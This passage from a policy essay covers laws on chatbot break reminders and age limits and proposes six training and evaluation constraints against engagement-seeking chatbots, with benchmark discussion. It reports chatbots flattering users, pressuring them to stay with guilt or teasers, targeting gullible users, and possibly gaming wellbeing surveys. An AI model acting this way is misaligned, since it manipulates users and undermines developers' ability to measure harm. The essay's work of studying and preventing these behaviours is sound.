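| Washington | Known minors, and users of chatbots aimed at minors | This is AI | At the start and every hour |
| California, SB 1119 | Minors | This is AI; usage reminders | No fixed interval |

A three-hour interval is too long for most users to see a reminder. The committee's analysis of SB 243 cites an estimate that Character.AI's average user spends around two hours a day on the service. Even someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would not see a three-hour reminder. Breaks between sessions make the problem worse if they reset the clock. Four 50-minute sessions add up to more than three hours, but Washington's hourly notice would appear only at the start of each because it counts continuous interaction. Oregon's law refers to three hours "of interaction", which could mean a running total. That reading would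 reach more heavy users.

Washington's hourly notice for minors is more frequent but includes only a statement that they are talking to AI, not a suggestion to take a break. This may protect a young child who is confused about what a character is. It is little help to Dana, who knows the companion is software and is still awake at one in the morning.

California may also have accidentally created a gap in its protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour break reminder. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it would take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws do, but the replacement safeguards don't begin until 1 July. On a plain reading, the state will have no statutory break reminder for half a year. Given the evidence on such reminders, this may matter little, but the deletion also removes a rule against sexually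 explicit material for minors, which is a more serious loss.

### Age restrictions

Age ratings did little to keep children away from loot boxes, because they mostly concerned content such as violence. The FIFA games, where Ethan bought his player packs, were rated 3 and over in Europe. China went further and tied game accounts to real identities, but children borrowed adults' accounts. The company Tencent responded in 2021 by asking some night-time players to scan their faces. Better enforcement is possible, but it reduces privacy for everyone, including adults.

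The new chatbot laws differ in how they treat a user's age. Washington's duties apply when a company knows that a user is a minor or aims its chatbot at minors. Oregon's also apply when the company has reason to believe a user is a minor, which discourages it from ignoring evidence such as a profile with many homework questions. California will rely on age signals from phones and computers. A parent who sets up a child's device can have it report an age bracket, which the company must use. This is less intrusive than a face scan, but a child who borrows a parent's tablet would look like an adult. Companies that don't want to determine age can instead apply the child protections to everyone.

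In October 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred under-18s from chatbots unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. He worried that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" (Newsday, 2025). This worry was realistic, because no company could guarantee the behaviour of a model that writes new text every time.

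A law that restricts features can end up excluding children from the platform. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform. A company will exclude young users if removing the features costs more than those users are worth to it. The EFF warned that the definition was broad enough to amount to a full ban.

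Some companies have set their own limits. Meta introduced daily time limits and summaries of teenagers' chats for parents, and OpenAI let parents link accounts and switch off features such as memory. Character.AI made the largest change, announcing in October 2025, after several lawsuits, that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. It phased in the ban over about a month, starting with a limit of two hours a day.

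A ban like this would probably help some teenagers who had tried and failed to quit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 teenage users have lost control of their use, and 20 of those move to another app when the ban begins. At most 30 would benefit immediately, while the other 950 would lose something that was not causing them this harm. The ban could still be worthwhile if it prevents many later cases or if the harm is severe. But some of the 950 may have relied on the app, like the user who said it had helped them manage their mental health. Gradual withdrawal would at least give them time to find other support.

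The new laws could provide a better test than company bans have. Oregon's and Washington's begin on 1 January 2027, and California's time limits follow on 1 July. Researchers could survey teenagers in these states and in similar states without such laws, before and after each date, about sleep, failed attempts to stop and use of rival apps. They would need to check separately whether the limits were working on teenagers' phones. They have less than a month left to run the first survey for Oregon and Washington.

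## Constraints on training and on how the model behaves

Laws on praise and goodbyes mostly apply to what a chatbot has already written. A developer can act earlier by changing what training rewards, how the model behaves in particular situations, and how the company chooses between versions of the model.

The table lists six such constraints and grades the evidence for each. A direct chatbot experiment varies something about a chatbot or its training and measures the result. An analogy from games applies findings about players to chatbot users. Inference alone means the reasoning is plausible but untested.

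| Constraint | Mechanism it blocks | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep reply continuation, session length and return visits out of the training reward and the launch decision | Selection of replies that prolong use | Direct experiment that such selection prolongs use; inference that ending it would reduce harm |
| 2. Limit the weight of thumbs-up data and check it against sycophancy tests | Training that teaches flattery | Direct experiments, some with simulated users |
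| 3. Accept a goodbye without guilt, alarm or a teaser | Pressure to stay | Direct experiments with adults |
| 4. Give praise only when the user's work or conduct warrants it | Flattery as a reward for chatting | Direct experiments on agreement; inference for compliments |
| 5. Judge versions on delayed outcomes | Choice of a version that pleases now and harms later | Direct experiments that the two can diverge; inference that the remedy works |
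| 6. Report results for minors and the heaviest users | Averages that hide harm to a few | Direct experiment with simulated users; analogy from games |

The experiments measured replies, messages, attitudes and loneliness. None measured loss of control, so even the best-supported constraint might prevent little addiction.

### Keeping usage out of the reward

Under the first constraint, the developer removes three signals from the data that trains the reward model: whether the user replied, how long the session lasted and whether the user came back. The developer also ignores these signals when deciding which version to release. Otherwise, an A/B test could bring back the pressure to increase engagement that training had avoided.

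Other signals can carry the same information. A system that counts "carried on without complaining" as satisfaction is still rewarding reply continuation. A cheap check is to take several thousand good replies, add a teaser to a copy of each, such as "but I haven't told you the strangest part", and have the reward model score both. If the copies score 0.4 higher on average, a typical pair implies that raters would prefer the teaser about

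$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4}} \approx 60\%$$

of the time. Training matched chatbots with and without usage signals would be a better test, but a much more expensive one.

The company can still record usage. Heavier use could count against a new version but never in its favour. For example, a jump in sessions at four in the morning is a good reason to re-examine that version.

One objection is that people return to a product because it is useful. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get what they came for. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

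That is often true, but a developer who compares versions by return rate can still pick the wrong one. Suppose 1,000 new users try each of two versions. A month later, 300 still use version A, of whom 280 are glad they do and 20 have tried to stop. Version B still has 320 users, but only 260 are glad and 60 have tried to stop. Version B has the higher retention but serves fewer people well. A short survey of returning users would reveal the difference.

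The main drawback of this constraint is the loss of a fast and plentiful signal. Chai's tests suggest that the loss may be bearable, because its filter for avoiding retries, which this constraint would allow, raised retention about twice as much as its filter for getting replies. The tests are also the best evidence for the constraint, because they show that selecting for replies lengthens conversations. Chai did not test whether the longer conversations harmed anyone.

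### Capping thumbs-up ratings

User ratings contain useful information, so the second constraint limits their weight without removing them. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because people give it to flattering answers as well as correct ones. A developer could therefore give more weight to thumbs-down ratings than to thumbs-up. Thumbs-down ratings still need checking, because people may also give them to accurate answers that contain bad news.

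To find a safe limit, the developer could train several copies of a model, each giving a different weight to thumbs-up data, and run the same sycophancy test on all of them. Suppose the copies fail 6 per cent of the test when the weight is zero or 5 per cent, 9 per cent when it is 10 per cent, and 17 per cent when it is 20 per cent. The developer would set the limit at 5 per cent, the highest weight tested that did not make the model more sycophantic.

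The test needs to cover personal conflicts as well as facts, because users most clearly prefer agreement when they ask about personal conflicts. It should also present the same request from users who seem gullible and users who seem independent, because standard sycophancy tests missed the targeting of gullible users that Williams and colleagues found. Ordinary safety training did little to stop this targeting, so a developer can't rely on that training to compensate for a bad reward.

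After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. This commitment will matter most when a version is popular and the evidence against it is hard to quantify.

Tightly limiting the weight of thumbs-up ratings in training has a drawback, because ratings also reveal harmless preferences about length, tone and humour. A crude sycophancy test could make matters worse by penalising a chatbot for acknowledging why someone is upset. The evidence for the limit is fairly strong, since experiments with people, analyses of reward models and simulated training all link approval to sycophancy. But no published trial has varied only the weight of these ratings in a real product.

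### Accepting a goodbye

The third constraint is that when a user clearly says goodbye, the chatbot accepts it and gives no new reason to stay. The reply can be kind, but it can't use guilt ("You're leaving me again?"), false alarm ("Wait, something's wrong!") or teasers ("I'll tell you my secret if you stay").

The rule needs an exception for safety. If someone who has been talking about feeling hopeless writes "goodbye, and thank you for everything", the chatbot should not simply wish them good night. Developers would have to train and test the model on such cases alongside ordinary goodbyes, because a model that learned the rule without the exception could be dangerous.

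A few hundred test goodbyes are too few for a large service. If a model passes all $n$ tests, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The well-being app Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but its true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a service that receives a million goodbyes a day would send 15,000 manipulative replies. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 tests without a failure. Some of these tests should come at the end of very long conversations, where goodbyes seem to be most common.

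This constraint has little downside for users. They might miss an occasional useful reminder, and role-play apps would need to detect when a user has stepped out of the story. It also has the most direct evidence, from the farewell experiments with adults. However, even the most effective tactic delayed people only briefly, so the case for the rule also depends on respecting a decision the user has already made.

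### Praise that depends on the work

The fourth constraint would stop a chatbot from complimenting users for sending messages. Instructions alone may not be enough, since the career-advice chatbot that Nepal and colleagues studied often praised people despite its instructions. A developer would probably also need to make the reward model penalise unearned praise.

To test the result, independent judges could sort essays into strong and weak before the chatbot comments on them. If it praises 60 per cent of the strong essays and 50 per cent of the weak ones, the contingency of its praise is 10 percentage points, and a student learns almost nothing from the praise. If it praises only 5 per cent of the weak ones, the contingency rises to 55 points. Judges could also sort accounts of arguments by whether the user behaved well or badly, though conduct is harder to grade.

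This constraint conflicts with the slot machine theory of chatbots. Earned praise is less frequent than automatic praise and may be harder to predict, so it could be more habit-forming if unpredictability were the main danger. But earned praise would reinforce writing good essays, whereas automatic praise can only reinforce chatting. The better reason for the constraint is that unearned praise misleads people.

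In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received approval for their conduct became surer that they were right and more inclined to use the chatbot again, which supports this reasoning. Those experiments tested agreement about a conflict, so extending the findings to everyday compliments, such as praise for a drawing or an essay, is an inference. And in the career-advice trial, the amount of praise did not predict how engaging people found the activities.

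Some users, especially discouraged ones, would miss the compliments. The chatbot could still encourage them without pretending that their work is good, for example by saying that many people find this chapter hard and offering to try the first step together.

### Warmth without pressure

Someone might object that rules about goodbyes and praise would make chatbots cold. Many people care about a chatbot's manner. Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that people missed GPT-4o so much after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 that the company quickly brought it back. Those users had lost something they valued, whether or not their attachment was good for them.

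A written rule can also remove more warmth than necessary. In October 2026, OpenAI cut much of the style guidance from the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out that phrases such as "kindness" and "love humanity" were also removed, and argued that these were never just matters of style.

The third and fourth constraints would still allow a warm reply such as "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow". To keep the model from becoming cold, a developer could have judges rate warmth and pressure separately, and accept a change only if pressure falls and warmth stays about the same.

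Other critics would say this leaves too much warmth in place. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that designs that evoke personality and warmth encourage people to treat chatbots as social beings. The UK trial by Kirk and colleagues gives them some support, since warmer versions increased attachment without measurably improving mental health. But removing pressure first is probably better, because making every chatbot impersonal would deprive many people of comfort to prevent a harm that researchers have not yet measured well.

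### Delayed outcomes and users' own judgement

The fifth constraint is to measure how people are doing weeks later, because a thumbs-up records only how a reply felt at the time. The measures are how people sleep, how much time they spend with others, and whether they are glad they used the chatbot as they did.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can measure some of these outcomes. The study randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day control group (a coefficient of −0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely than the control group two weeks after they went back to AI (−0.16).

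Companionship can't easily explain the result, because 84.4 per cent of participants said they used AI most often for productivity. Some reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. However, everyone knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers or prompted them to make plans with friends.

Switching between two versions of a chatbot would probably affect users much less than giving up AI would. A study needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, and about 25,000 for a difference of 0.025. If one user in twenty answers a survey, the company would have to invite half a million users of each version to reach the larger sample. That is impractical for a small app but feasible for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

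Time is a bigger constraint. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, roughly one every two to three months, so waiting a month for results would slow development considerably. A company could release a version provisionally, keep some users on the old one and reverse the change if the later results were bad. It could also learn which quick measures best predict the delayed ones.

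The company should use these outcomes to evaluate versions of the model, but not as part of the training reward. A model rewarded for good survey answers might learn to influence the answers, perhaps by telling users how much better they seem. Surveys that do not mention the chatbot, and records such as sleep data that users agree to share, would be harder for the model to influence.

Judging a chatbot by its users' sleep limits what a company may count as success, but it does not end anyone's conversation. An adult may still reasonably decide that a good story is worth a tired morning. One of the constraint's measures is the user's own later opinion. If Dana, the teenager who has twice failed to cut down, wishes in the morning that the chat had ended earlier, it is hardly paternalistic to count her opinion.

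The objection is stronger when people endorse use that seems bad for them. A company should generally give an adult's considered judgement more weight than a sleep target, though for a 13-year-old it would be reasonable to give sleep more weight. Later endorsement is also an imperfect measure, because a sycophantic chatbot can persuade people that it was right all along. Measuring time with friends as well gives some protection against that.

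The large French trial supports the reasoning behind this constraint, since participants enjoyed their conversations but became lonelier. No one has yet shown that companies produce better chatbots when they judge versions on delayed outcomes.

### How an average can hide serious harm

Suppose that a company tests a more affectionate chatbot on 50,000 people, with another 50,000 on the old version. After a month, everyone rates their well-being from 0 to 100. The new version makes 98 per cent of users 1 point better off and 2 per cent of users 20 points worse off. The average change is

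$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-20) = +0.58$$

In the test, 1,000 people, or 2 per cent, are much worse off with the new version. It still looks like a clear success, because the margin of error is about 0.25 if scores have a standard deviation of 20. Heath reported that ChatGPT reached 700 million people a week in August 2025, and 2 per cent of them would be 14 million people.

The harm would look like an improvement in the engagement figures. Suppose the users harmed by the new version go from 100 to 200 messages a day, while everyone else still averages 20. The overall average rises from 21.6 to 23.6, a 9 per cent increase that comes entirely from the harmed users.

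Now suppose that all 1,000 harmed users were among the heaviest 5 per cent of users before the test. That group has 2,500 people, and its average change is

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 1 + 1{,}000 \times (-20)}{2{,}500} = -7.4$$

with a margin of error of about 1.1. A result that was invisible in the full sample is obvious in a group one-twentieth the size.

The company has to define heavy users by their use before the test. If it defines them by their use during the test, the new version may turn some people into heavy users, and the heavy users of the two versions will no longer be comparable. The company should also choose which groups to check in advance. Someone who checks 20 unrelated groups has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

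Reporting by group will miss the harm if the affected people are spread evenly across ages and levels of use. The company should also report how many people got much worse. If 10 per cent of users would normally drop by at least 10 points in a month, the new version would raise that share to nearly 12 per cent.

The constraint costs money, because studying small groups requires large samples, and it reduces privacy somewhat, because the company must estimate who is under 18. Bad results could also attract lawsuits, which gives companies a reason not to measure the effects. An independent auditor could hold the data and publish only the results for each group.

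The best direct evidence that averages can mislead comes from Williams and colleagues, whose model learned to encourage harmful behaviour almost exclusively in the susceptible 2 per cent of simulated users. In an analogous case from gaming, removing loot boxes from Heroes of the Storm reduced spending mainly among problem gamblers. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that the link Zhang and colleagues found in a survey of chatbot users, between confiding in a chatbot and low well-being, was strongest among people with the fewest others to talk to. The survey cannot show which came first, but it identifies a group that companies should examine separately.

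### What developers promise and what they have measured

OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

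In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should instead raise things the user may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and leave the decision to the user. This is close to the second and fifth constraints. But it describes how a model should reply, so a company could follow it and still choose between versions of the model by how often users return.

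OpenAI has added more specific principles for teenagers. *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* lists them as putting safety first, encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources, treating teenagers as teenagers, and setting clear expectations.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is more explicit about engagement. It says that Claude models should avoid sycophancy and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that is not in the user's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. The constitution allows Claude to be engaging only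 in the way a trusted friend is, and also describes moralising as disrespectful.

Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI said that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals.

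OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, released on 3 October 2025, and reported that this work led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. For example, if 20 in 100 replies had fallen short before the update, 4 to 7 would do so afterwards.

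That is a substantial improvement by OpenAI's own standard. But the figure covers general distress as well as emotional reliance, and it measures replies rather than what happens to users. Dana could get an acceptable reply every time and still be chatting at three in the morning. OpenAI's month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab came closer to measuring outcomes for users because it tracked loneliness and dependence, though only in adults.

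Anthropic has published evaluations of sycophancy. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations to see how often AI undermines people's own judgement about beliefs, values or actions, and concluded that the potential for this "appears to be increasing". Publishing an unflattering trend is a good sign, and real conversations can reveal problems that scripted tests miss. But a conversation log cannot show whether someone slept or saw their friends afterwards. Anthropic also requires users to be at least 18, so it has no official group of minors to report on, although some will use Claude anyway.

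Companies' promises and practice may differ most on return visits. Anthropic says it wants to avoid AI exploiting people's emotions to increase engagement or revenue, whether through training or business incentives. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention. Two months later, according to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT set a target for raising daily use. Such a target need not lead to manipulation, but it gives staff a reason to prefer the version of the model that people return to, whatever its written principles are.

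### Benchmarks for retention-seeking replies

Outsiders cannot see a company's reward model or launch decisions, but they can test its chatbot. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. They gave the prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies, including their own.

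The judging models found "user retention" in 77 per cent of replies to the prompts designed to provoke it. The rate ranged from 41 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97 per cent for Llama 3 70B. They found sycophancy in only 13 per cent of replies to the prompts designed to provoke that. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with the judging models on user retention 81 to 88 per cent of the time.

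Kran and colleagues defined user retention as attempting to foster a sense of friendship, so the retention score does not mean that these chatbots tried to stop people from leaving. The researchers also deliberately used prompts that asked for friendship or emotional support. In one example, a lonely user describes a terrible day and says they could really use a friend. A kind answer could easily count as retention-seeking, even if it also suggested phoning a sister. Each test had only one reply, so it could not show what happens when a user says goodbye after an hour.

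The low sycophancy score is equally hard to interpret, because those prompts asked models to endorse conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, such as the idea that the Earth is flat. A model can reject those claims and still tell someone they were right to insult a friend.

The models in DarkBench date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. But retention scores ranged from 41 to 84 per cent among the four Claude models. Even one company's models can differ widely, so developers should test every version.

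Two other benchmarks address some of these weaknesses. INTIMA, from researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, uses prompts based on what users of AI companions write on Reddit. It separates replies that reinforce companionship from replies that maintain boundaries, so a chatbot can get credit for being kind while pointing the user towards other people. HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests models under their ordinary instructions, under instructions to put well-being first and under instructions to disregard it. The last condition matters because a companion app may run on another company's model and add its own instructions.

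A benchmark for the third constraint would need long conversations, many ways of saying goodbye and separate scores for warmth and pressure. It would also need new prompts regularly, because developers could train a model to pass a fixed set without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

### When competitors do not follow

A company may accept all six constraints and still fear losing users to a less careful rival. The fear is reasonable for some tactics. Suppose two companion apps have 500 users each, and either can win 50 users from the other by using teasers when the other does not. Each company then does better by using teasers, whatever the other does. If both use them, each still has 500 users, but all 1,000 people get teasers.

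Needy and controlling replies put people off in the farewell experiments, so competition may discourage them without a rule. Teasers did not put people off, so they are the tactic that most needs a rule binding every company.

How a company makes money also affects its incentive to prolong conversations. An app that charges for extra messages earns more when a character keeps a user up by starting an argument at bedtime. A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains when users stay subscribed, but it earns nothing extra from a longer session and has to pay for the computing behind each additional message. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. A flat fee removes some of the incentive to prolong each session, but it strengthens the incentive to bring people back.

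A company can adopt some of the constraints without waiting for its rivals. Testing how the model handles goodbyes and checking whether a reward model scores teasers higher take little work, and neither requires giving up a useful feature. A company gives up more by ignoring return visits when it decides what to launch, and outsiders cannot easily verify that it has done so. A regulator or auditor with access to the records of those decisions could check whether rivals were doing the same.
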